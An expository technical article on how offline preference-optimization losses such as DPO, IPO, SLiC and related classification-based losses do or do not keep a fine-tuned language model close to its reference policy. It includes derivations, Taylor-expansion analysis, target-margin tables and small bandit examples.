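# Implicit regularization in offline preference losses

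## How offline preference losses are derived

Offline preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Training uses only the responses already in the dataset, and the model generates no new ones. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are similar methods. All three minimize a loss that depends on the probabilities the model gives to the two responses in a pair.

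The part of these losses that compares responses has no separate term to keep the model near its starting point. Researchers still credit the losses with keeping it there, because the usual derivation begins from an objective that has such a term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard interpretation, that the constraint enters the DPO loss implicitly through the starting model in the formula. This is implicit regularization, where regularization means any device that stops a model from moving too far to fit its data. How much of it a loss really supplies depends on the derivation's steps and what each one assumes.

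### Preference data and the regularized objective

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The preference literature calls the model a policy, π(y|x), which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Everything below holds for one prompt at a time, so the notation omits x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on good example responses. A rater then sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The preferred response is y_w ("winning") and the rejected one is y_l ("losing").

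The data distribution, μ, is the distribution that produced the responses. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference policy, so μ and π_ref are the same. In practice they can differ, because most people would rather reuse a public dataset than pay for a new one. For their summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that another team had gathered on samples from a different, though similarly trained, model. Their dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from an unidentified large model. No matching reference policy was available, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses. This brings π_ref closer to μ, but the two still differ.

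RLHF turns such comparisons into a policy in two stages. The first fits a reward model, a function r(y) that gives each response a single score. To connect scores with choices it needs a model of how raters choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Bradley-Terry also restricts how preferences can combine. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 94% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, lists cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and disagreement between groups of annotators among the known violations of the model. Under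 the Bradley-Terry assumption, though, fitting the reward is ordinary maximum likelihood, which means choosing r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset.

The second stage looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to the reference:

maximize over π: E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence in the second term, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log π(y)/π_ref(y)], averages the log-ratio over responses that the trained policy itself generates. The log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become relative to the reference. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that maximizes reward without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring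 answers. Because text is discrete, the objective cannot be differentiated directly through the generated responses, so RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples from the model throughout training.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO avoids the second stage because the objective has an exact solution that one can write down. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

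E_{y∼π}[log π(y)/π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With π* defined this way, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Z depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on π, so only the KL term needs to be minimized. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes π* as a tilted distribution and interprets it in Bayesian terms, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

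Knowing the formula does not make π* easy to use, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

The awkward constant is still there, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences of rewards. Subtracting r(B) from r(A) removes it:

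r(A) − r(B) = β·[log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π*(B)/π_ref(B))].

The probability that raters prefer A to B is σ of the right-hand side, which contains no reward model and no Z. What remains is to put a trainable policy π in place of the unknown π* and fit it by maximum likelihood. Write ρ for the margin, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

ρ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

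The DPO loss is then

L_DPO = −E_{(y_w,y_l)∼μ}[log σ(βρ)].

This is the reward-fitting loss from the first stage of RLHF with a change of variables. The quantity β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, replaces the reward. Computing the loss requires the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair under the policy and under the reference. When training begins, π equals π_ref, so every margin is zero. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight β·σ(−βρ) that is largest for pairs where y_l has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

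### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and raters prefer A 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8, so the reward gap r(A) − r(B) is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.386. Only the gap matters, so we can set r(B) = 0 and r(A) = 1.386.

With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the weight of A by e^1.386 = 4 and leaves the weight of B unchanged. The weights become 2 and 0.5, which sum to Z = 2.5, so the optimal policy is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is about 0.916, which is higher than the value for either the reference policy or always answering A. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.693 and no penalty. Always answering A has a reward of 1.386 and a KL penalty of 0.693, for the same net value of 0.693.

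Halving β to 0.5 doubles the exponent, so A's reference weight is multiplied by 16 and the optimal policy assigns about 0.94 to A and 0.06 to B. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the optimal policy gives B a probability of roughly one in a million. The raters' preferences are the same in each case, but a smaller β penalizes departures from the reference less, so the same reward gap produces a larger margin. The margin is 1.386 at β = 1, 2.77 at β = 0.5 and 13.9 at β = 0.1.

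Minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy without computing a reward. Averaged over the raters' choices, the loss on this pair is −0.8·log σ(βρ) − 0.2·log σ(−βρ), where ρ is now A's log-ratio minus B's. It is smallest when σ(βρ) = 0.8, or ρ = 1.386/β. Since there are only two responses, this margin and the requirement that their probabilities sum to one determine the policy.

The optimal policy also depends on the reference, because the data determine only how far the balance between A and B moves from where the reference sets it. If π_ref gives A only 0.1 and B 0.9, then at β = 1 the optimal policy gives A about 0.31 and B about 0.69. The margin is still 1.386, but the trained model mostly produces the response that raters like less.

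### The equivalence argument and its premises

The claim that DPO carries a KL constraint depends on whether minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then solving the KL-regularized objective exactly. If it does, the policy is subject to a KL penalty with weight β, even though no such term appears in training. The two methods give the same policy only if several conditions hold.

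Training must reach the global minimum of the loss for the formula for π* to apply. The formula describes the policy at that minimum, not the policies along the way. Raheja and Pochhi note in their survey that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimization. Real training runs stop after a set number of steps, often well short of any minimum.

The policy must also be free to take any form. Rafailov and colleagues derive π* for what they call a general non-parametric policy class, in which each response's probability can be set independently as long as the total is one. A neural network has finitely many parameters and shares them across all responses, so it may be unable to represent π*. The DPO loss and the KL-regularized objective can then lead to different approximations to π*, because the DPO loss averages its errors over pairs from μ, while the KL-regularized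 objective averages over responses from π.

The comparisons must also cover every response the policy could give, and they must link those responses together. A dataset that only compares A with B and C with D doesn't determine how the policy should divide probability between the two pairs. The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, or the implicit reward is undefined for that response. Language models normally meet this condition, but coverage is much harder to achieve because a prompt admits so many responses.

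DPO needs the Bradley-Terry assumption to claim that the reward implied by the learned policy is the one that generated the raters' choices. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that DPO and IPO are both cases of a more general preference objective, which has the same optimum as DPO only under the Bradley-Terry assumption. It adds that the IPO loss does not need this assumption.

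Rafailov and colleagues ran one experiment in which several of these conditions nearly held. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in every pair. The data therefore came from the reference policy, and the true reward was known. They tracked reward and KL divergence across 22 training runs of several methods, and DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, ahead even of PPO with access to the true reward. This is decent evidence that a DPO policy can stay near its reference when μ and π_ref match, but weaker evidence for the equivalence. If PPO with the true reward had reached the optimum of its objective, no method could have beaten it on this trade-off, so at least one of the two supposedly equivalent procedures fell short of its global solution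 in this experiment.

The argument does not depend on the logistic form of the DPO loss. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider any loss of the form E_{(y_w,y_l)∼μ}[f(βρ)], where f is a function of one number. DPO uses f(z) = −log σ(z), and other choices of f give IPO and the comparison term of SLiC. They prove (Theorem 1) that the global minimizer of such a loss is also the solution of the KL-regularized objective for a reward function that globally minimizes E_{(y_w,y_l)∼μ}[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))]. This holds because any reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where π is the optimal policy for that reward. The constant cancels in the difference r(y_w) − r(y_l), so the reward loss of any reward equals the policy loss of its optimal policy, and a minimizer of one loss corresponds to a minimizer of the other.

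Tang and colleagues need no assumption about how raters choose, so they can drop Bradley-Terry, but their conclusion is weaker. Their theorem shows that the learned policy is optimal for *a* reward that minimizes the loss. When the data leave some responses uncompared, many rewards do so, each with its own optimal policy. Every policy that is positive wherever π_ref is positive solves the KL-regularized objective for some reward, namely its own implicit reward, because substituting r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) into the formula for π* gives back π. This is true however far the policy is from π_ref, so being optimal for some reward does not keep a policy close to the reference. Any restraint has to come from the comparisons, through the margins that they and the loss together determine.

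Tang and colleagues themselves warn that the equivalence argument depends heavily on global minimization, which training may not achieve. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) focuses on coverage, arguing that the DPO and IPO losses keep the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) near its value under the reference but do not keep π(y) itself near π_ref(y). It adds that the optimal policy is not unique when there are too few comparisons, which is almost always the case. This leaves open what the loss constrains if a premise fails.

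## One family of losses and its behaviour near the reference policy

The equivalence argument describes the policy only at the global minimum of the loss, but training starts with π equal to π_ref and every margin at zero. The shape of the loss around that starting point shows more directly what keeps the policy close to π_ref. Members of the GPO family differ only in the function f that they apply to βρ, so the slope and curvature of f at zero are enough to compare them as long as margins stay small.

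### Reward learning as binary classification

Tang and colleagues derive the family by treating reward learning as binary classification, the task of predicting which of two labels an example has. Each example is a pair of responses (y₁, y₂), labelled +1 if the rater prefers y₁ and −1 if the rater prefers y₂. A classifier outputs a real number whose sign is its prediction. Multiplying this output by the label gives a quantity z that is positive when the prediction is correct. The natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

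The 0-1 loss is flat except for a jump at z = 0, so its gradient cannot guide training. Classification methods replace it with a surrogate f(z), usually a convex function, whose slope never decreases as z grows. Statisticians have studied such surrogates for decades, and any of them can become a preference loss. In a reward model, the classifier's output is the difference r(y₁) − r(y₂), so z is r(y_w) − r(y_l). Replacing this difference with βρ, as in the DPO derivation, turns the reward loss into a loss on the policy.

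A classifier based on the difference of two scores gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent the cyclic preferences that a general classifier could. Tang and colleagues attribute this restriction to the RLHF objective, which maximizes one number per response, rather than to the choice of f.

The table lists six surrogates. Existing preference methods already used three of them, and the other three gave new methods. In the table, z stands for βρ, and the relative strength is the ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)|, which the expansion below explains.

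| Classification loss | f(z) | Preference method | f'(0) | f''(0) | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC, without its supervised term | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

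The choice of f affects what the reward model learns. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry raters, the best reward is the true one plus a constant. With the squared loss, the best reward for a response is its average probability of beating another response drawn from μ, up to scale and a constant. The squared-loss result needs no assumption about the raters, and Tang and colleagues point out that it gives another way to derive IPO.

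### Why f must slope downwards at zero

Some convex functions would make bad preference losses, so Tang and colleagues require f'(0) < 0, which ensures that increasing the margin from zero lowers the loss. For a pair on which raters always agree, this puts the minimum of a convex f at a positive margin.

The condition also works when raters disagree. Suppose they prefer A to B with probability p, and let m be β times A's log-ratio minus B's. The average loss on the pair is

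p·f(m) + (1 − p)·f(−m),

and its slope at m = 0 is (2p − 1)·f'(0). If p is above 1/2, the slope is negative and the minimum of this convex function lies at a positive m. If p is below 1/2, the minimum lies at a negative m. The best margin therefore always has the sign that the majority of raters would give it. This property is called Bayes consistency, after the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the more probable label every time and so makes the fewest possible errors.

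Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, determined which surrogates have it. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever p differs from 1/2, forcing the output to have the wrong sign (or be zero) strictly raises the lowest achievable average loss. They proved that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The hinge loss meets this condition because its kink is at z = 1.

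A kink at zero, however, can make a reasonable-looking loss fail. Their example is e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. For any p between 1/3 and 2/3, the average loss is smallest at exactly zero. A policy trained with this loss would learn nothing from a pair on which raters split 60 to 40.

Bartlett and colleagues also bounded how many extra classification errors can remain when the surrogate loss is close to its minimum. If the average loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate exceeds the best achievable rate by at most 1 percentage point for the hinge loss, 10 points for the truncated quadratic loss and about 14 points for the exponential loss. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that the hinge loss ranks responses better in practice.

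The guarantees also assume a classifier that can give any output for any pair. When outputs are differences of two scores, Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of the results carry over if the Bradley-Terry model is roughly right. Even a correct sign means only that the ratio of A's probability to B's is higher than under the reference policy, so B may still be the more likely response.

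### Expanding the loss around the reference policy

To find where the restraint comes from, Tang and colleagues take a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates f near zero by the parabola with the same value, slope and curvature there:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f'(0)·βρ + ½·f''(0)·β²ρ².

Averaging over the pairs in the data gives

E_μ[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)·β·E_μ[ρ] + f''(0)·β²·E_μ[½ρ²],

where E_μ is short for the expectation over pairs (y_w, y_l) drawn from μ.

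The constant f(0) has no effect on training. In the first-order term, f'(0) is negative, so a larger average margin lowers the loss. Minimising this term shifts probability from rejected responses towards preferred ones, and minimising it alone would keep increasing the margin.

The second-order term counteracts this. The quantity E_μ[½ρ²] is the offline penalty, which Tang and colleagues call the μ-weighted squared loss. Because the margin is squared, swapping the winner and the loser of a pair leaves the penalty unchanged, so the raters' judgements enter the approximation only through the first-order term. The penalty depends on which responses are in the data and on how far their relative probabilities have moved.

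The offline penalty is zero when π equals π_ref, but it can also be zero when they differ. The margin depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so if training halves both from their values under π_ref, the penalty for that pair is still zero. Tang and colleagues' statement that a zero penalty means π(y) = π_ref(y) for every response in the support of the data is therefore too strong in general.

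The penalty has no effect at the first training step, because the gradient of ½ρ² is ρ times the gradient of ρ, and ρ is zero at that point. Every loss in the table therefore starts by moving the policy in the same direction, though by different amounts. The penalty's influence increases as the margins grow.

### Relative strength

The penalty's influence relative to the preference term depends on the ratio of their coefficients, f''(0)·β² / (|f'(0)|·β) = κβ, where κ = |f''(0)/f'(0)|. Although β only multiplies the margin in the loss, it works as a regularization strength because doubling it doubles the preference term but quadruples the penalty.

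Completing the square turns the comparison into an equivalence. When f''(0) is positive, the expansion for each pair is

a constant + [f'(0)²/(2f''(0))]·(κβρ − 1)².

The factor in front of the bracketed square does not affect where the minimum is, and what remains is the IPO loss with κβ in place of β. Tang and colleagues conclude that near the reference policy, any smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with a rescaled coefficient. (One line of their proof squares the average margin where it should average the squared margin, but the final formula is correct.)

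For the logistic loss, f'(z) = −σ(−z) and f''(z) = σ(z)·σ(−z), so at zero the slope is −1/2, the curvature is 1/4 and κ is 1/2. DPO therefore needs twice IPO's β for the same initial regularization, so DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with β = 0.05. The Savage loss also has κ = 1/2. The exponential and truncated quadratic losses have κ = 1, the same as the squared loss. The hinge loss has κ = 0, so its second-order term vanishes.

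Multiplying a loss by a constant leaves κ unchanged because it scales the slope and curvature equally, but rescaling z changes κ. For example, replacing f(z) with f(2z) doubles κ, which has the same effect as doubling β. The values in the table are therefore useful for converting a setting of β from one loss to another. A low κ is not a defect in a loss, because a larger β compensates for it.

### What the expansion leaves out

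The parabola is accurate only while βρ is small. At βρ = 1 the logistic loss is 0.313 and the parabola is 0.318. At βρ = 4 the loss has fallen to 0.018, but the parabola has risen back to 0.693, its value at βρ = 0.

A smaller β does not fix this at the end of training, because the margins then grow in proportion to 1/β. In the earlier example, where raters prefer A 80% of the time, the DPO loss has its minimum at βρ = 1.386 for every β, and the approximation gives a fairly close 1.2. If raters prefer A 99% of the time, the true value is 4.60 and the approximation gives 1.96. As preferences become more one-sided, the loss's behaviour at the reference policy predicts the end of training less accurately.

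The hinge loss is an extreme case because it is linear for all βρ below 1. In that region it rewards larger margins and includes no offline penalty. It stops rewarding them only at the kink at βρ = 1, beyond which the loss is zero, and derivatives at zero carry no information about the kink. Tang and colleagues therefore exclude SLiC from the expansion.

The exponential loss has the same κ as the squared loss, but the squared loss rises again beyond βρ = 1, whereas the exponential loss keeps falling. When Tang and colleagues measured KL divergence during training at large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to its reference. The hinge loss came next, and the exponential, logistic and Savage losses let the policy move furthest. A ranking by κ alone would have misplaced both the exponential and the hinge loss, so the behaviour of f at large margins matters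 too.

### Losses that are not convex

The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe their family as built from convex functions. The loss has a negative second derivative wherever βρ is below −log 2, or about −0.69. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced it in 2008 in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, partly to show that classifiers don't need convex losses. In their experiments, a boosting algorithm based on the Savage loss was less sensitive to outliers than the usual ones.

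The insensitivity comes from the loss's small slope where the policy strongly disagrees with the rater. At βρ = −5, the slope is about −0.013 for the Savage loss and about −0.99 for the logistic loss. Under the Savage loss, a mislabelled pair in this region therefore does little damage, but a correctly labelled pair that the policy gets badly wrong receives almost no correction either.

The slip affects only part of the theory. The equivalence theorem doesn't use convexity, and the Taylor expansion requires only that the loss be twice differentiable. The Savage loss is also Bayes consistent, because its average over raters with preference probability p is smallest where σ(βρ) = p, as with the logistic loss. But the general proof that f'(0) < 0 implies consistency relies on convexity, as do the arguments about training at large margins.

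Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for new members of the family automatically. They prompted GPT-4 to write a loss function as code, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with it and scored the model on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. They then reported the score back to GPT-4 and asked for another loss. After about 100 candidates, they singled out one that they named DiscoPOP:

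f(z) = (1 − σ(z/τ))·log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/τ)·e^(−z), with τ = 0.05.

This loss blends the logistic and exponential losses, using a weight that switches rapidly from one to the other around z = 0. The exponential loss is higher there (1 against 0.693), so the switch creates a bump. The slope at zero is about +0.78, which violates the condition f'(0) < 0. A gradient step from the reference policy therefore lowers the margin of the preferred response. Lu and colleagues call the gradient at the starting point surprising and suggest it might help by acting as a curriculum or by adding randomness.

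DiscoPOP still did somewhat better than DPO on dialogue and about as well on summarization, so a wrong initial slope does not have to ruin training, but it does make the method fragile. The formula has a local minimum at βρ ≈ −0.12, which is a margin of about −2.4 at β = 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues used in their search, and about −12 at β = 0.01. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews at β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect that this local minimum was the cause. At β = 2.5 and above, training collapsed after a sharp spike in the loss.

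*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a different space, limited to functions with adjustable parameters. It tunes these functions on simulated control tasks and transfers the result to language models. It suggests that its learned functions could be combined with the DiscoPOP loss.

More theoretical work examines which losses are statistically proper. A loss on probability estimates is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any strictly monotone preference loss, convex or not, comes from a strictly proper loss combined with a link function, an increasing function that turns margins into probabilities. It also replaces Bradley-Terry with a broader model of choice in which raters may abstain, and shows that the same loss is compatible with any choice model of this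 kind.

GPO limits that freedom because it applies the same f whichever response wins. The choice of f therefore determines the best margin for each preference probability, and only one link function recovers the raters' true probabilities from those margins.

The theorem covers the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, which decrease everywhere. It excludes the squared loss, which rises again beyond βρ = 1, and Zhou and colleagues cite IPO as a method that depends on such a loss. The same criterion excludes DiscoPOP. The exclusion is less serious for IPO than it may appear, because if the policy can set each pair's margin freely, the average squared loss is smallest at βρ = 2p − 1, and p can still be recovered from that value.

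Zhou and colleagues designed a non-convex loss that matches the exponential loss exactly around zero and levels off for strongly negative margins, and tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model. Its three versions won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of head-to-head comparisons with the exponential loss, averaged over two runs. All three have the same Taylor expansion at the reference policy, so any real difference between them must come from pairs whose margins became clearly negative during training. With only two runs, much of the spread could be noise.

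## How far each loss pushes a preferred response

If every rater prefers A to B, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows. The IPO loss on the same pair is smallest at a margin of 1/β and rises on either side. This difference is visible in the target margin, ρ*, but not in an expansion of the losses around the reference policy. The target margin is the margin that minimizes a loss for a pair with a given preference probability.

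### Target margins for one pair

As before, raters prefer A to B with probability p, and m is β times A's log-ratio minus B's. The average loss is p·f(m) + (1 − p)·f(−m). Raters who chose A contribute the first part, which falls as m grows from zero, and raters who chose B contribute the second, which rises. For a smooth loss, the target is where the two slopes cancel:

p·f'(m) = (1 − p)·f'(−m).

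For the logistic loss, the condition is p·σ(−m) = (1 − p)·σ(m), which gives σ(m) = p, as in the earlier example with two responses. Solving for m gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. The Savage loss has the same solution. For the exponential loss, the condition is p·e^(−m) = (1 − p)·e^m, so m is half the log-odds. This target is smaller because the exponential loss grows so quickly on labels that contradict the policy's ranking that a few raters who chose B can offset a large majority.

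The squared loss has its minimum at m = 2p − 1, which solves p(m − 1) + (1 − p)(m + 1) = 0 and never exceeds 1. The truncated quadratic loss equals the squared loss between m = −1 and m = 1, so it has its minimum at the same m unless the raters are unanimous.

The hinge loss has a slope of −1 everywhere below its kink at m = 1, so the average loss has a constant slope of 1 − 2p between m = −1 and m = 1. If p is above 1/2, this slope is negative, and minimizing the loss moves the margin to m = 1 even when the majority is slim.

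The table gives the formulas for p above 1/2 and the resulting margins at β = 0.1.

| Loss | Target βρ* | ρ* at p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 4.1 | 13.9 | 46 | unbounded |
| Exponential | ½·log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.0 | 6.9 | 23 | unbounded |
| Squared (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 2 | 6 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 2 | 6 | 9.8 | anything from 10 up |
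| Hinge (SLiC's comparison term) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | anything from 10 up |

A margin of ρ multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^ρ. At p = 0.8, this factor is about a million for the logistic loss, as in the earlier example, but only about 400 for the squared loss. In a long response, a small shift at each of several hundred tokens can produce factors this large, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

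The table also shows that no fixed conversion of β makes DPO equivalent to IPO, because the ratio that gives them the same target changes with p. For preferences close to even, DPO's β must be twice IPO's, which agrees with the relative strengths at the reference policy. It must be 2.3 times as large at p = 0.8 and 4.7 times as large at p = 0.99, and at p = 1 no finite β is large enough.

### Why unanimous labels remove DPO's constraint

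The case p = 1 was the main reason for developing IPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective:

maximize over π: E_{y∼π, y'∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref),

where p(y ≻ y') is the probability that raters prefer y to y', Ψ is any non-decreasing function and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

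The log-odds function gives great weight to differences between near-certain preferences. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to about 0.9975 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. When response A is always preferred to response B (p = 1), the log-odds are infinite, so Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap between them. The KL penalty for putting all the probability on A is only −log π_ref(A), which is finite. The infinite reward gap outweighs this penalty for every τ, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

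Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though real preferences seldom are. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, three raters will all agree in 52% of cases. A pair labelled only once always appears to have a preference probability of exactly 1, and in this example the label favours B a fifth of the time. An equivalence theorem in the same paper explicitly assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimizer, to exclude infinite rewards. When each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label, that assumption fails throughout the dataset.

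RLHF starts from the same preference labels as DPO, but Azar and colleagues argue that its separate reward model helps the KL penalty restrain the policy in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels and gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can counter. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward for a response is then its average win rate against μ, which is also what a reward model learns from the squared loss. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the optimal policy's margin between any two responses can't exceed 1/τ. Azar and colleagues show that minimizing a squared loss on the sampled labels, (ρ − 1/(2τ))², gives this policy when μ and π_ref have the same support. Their τ is half the β used here. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin on a pair labelled once is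 5, compared with 10 for β = 0.1 in the table.

The argument assumes that the policy can fit every pair separately. A neural network shares its parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can offset each other even if no pair has more than one label. Tang and colleagues expect DPO and similar losses to be reasonably well behaved in practice because preferences over responses are almost never deterministic. This is a fair description of raters, but the loss is computed from their labels, and a single label doesn't record disagreement. How much the raters' disagreement affects the policy therefore depends on how much the network averages over similar pairs rather than memorizing individual ones.

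### Three responses ranked by three labels

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit, a problem in which the policy only chooses among a few fixed actions. Here the actions are three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy is uniform. The dataset has three labels, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C.

Let u be the margin of A over B and v the margin of B over C. The margin of A over C must then be u + v. With the squared loss and β = 1, the quantity to minimize is

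(u − 1)² + (v − 1)² + (u + v − 1)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2 and u + 2v = 2, so u = v = 2/3. The three margins are u = 2/3, v = 2/3 and u + v = 4/3. They cannot all equal the target of 1, because the third is the sum of the other two. With a uniform reference, the probabilities are proportional to e^(4/3), e^(2/3) and 1, or about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

All three margins are proportional to 1/β. At β = 10 the policy is almost uniform, with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of 0.999, so IPO can also produce a nearly deterministic policy, but its advantage in this example is that a larger β prevents this.

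The DPO loss on the same data has no minimum. All three labels agree with the ranking A, B, C, so doubling every margin lowers every term of the loss. β affects how quickly the policy approaches certainty but not which policy it converges to. Azar and colleagues trained policies with both losses for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, and DPO converged to always choosing A at every τ they tried. When Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment at β = 1 with all six losses, the exponential and Savage losses also converged to A, and the other three stayed closer to the reference.

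DPO's behaviour here depends on the labels being consistent. If C had beaten A, the labels would form a cycle and the three margins would sum to zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, it would then be lowest when all three margins are zero, which is the reference policy. In general, the DPO loss has a finite minimum only if, for every way of splitting the compared responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. A single labelled pair never meets this condition, because one of its responses has no wins.

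Two other examples in the paper are less convincing. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of C, a response that never wins, to zero, but their dataset contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A, so neither loss depends on C. Adding a win for B over C does produce the effect, because DPO then moves C's probability towards zero while IPO stops at a margin of 1/β between B and C. In another example, with four responses and partly cyclic preferences, they report that DPO selects a response with an average win rate of about 0.50 over one with 0.69. If all pairs are equally common, the minimum of the DPO loss ranks responses by average win rate, so the reported result can't be that minimum.

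### Slowing down, stopping and pulling back

The bandit results depend on how f behaves at large positive margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses always slope downwards, so a label that agrees with the policy's ranking always increases the margin. But by βρ = 5 the slope has shrunk to about −0.007 for the logistic and exponential losses and −0.0001 for the Savage loss, a tiny fraction of its size at the reference policy.

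Tang and colleagues say that the vanishing gradient leaves the regularization in place, but a vanishing gradient only slows the policy down, because nothing in the loss opposes a larger margin on a unanimous pair. If a parameter update of a given size always changes the margin by the same amount, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the margin grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each increase of 1/β then multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, for example, reaching a margin of 60 takes about 2.7 times as many steps as reaching 50.

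The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat beyond βρ = 1, so training on a pair stops there. In the bandit at β = 1, both losses are zero whenever u and v are at least 1. Gradient descent from the reference with small steps leads to the edge of that region, where the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Neither loss shrinks a margin that has grown too large, for example through training on other pairs.

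The squared loss does reverse it. In the bandit it holds A's margin over C at 4/3, below the 2 that the flat-tailed losses allow, which brings A and B closer together. But the squared loss also penalizes confident correct rankings. A pair at βρ = 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round at βρ = −1. Part of the training signal therefore lowers margins on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

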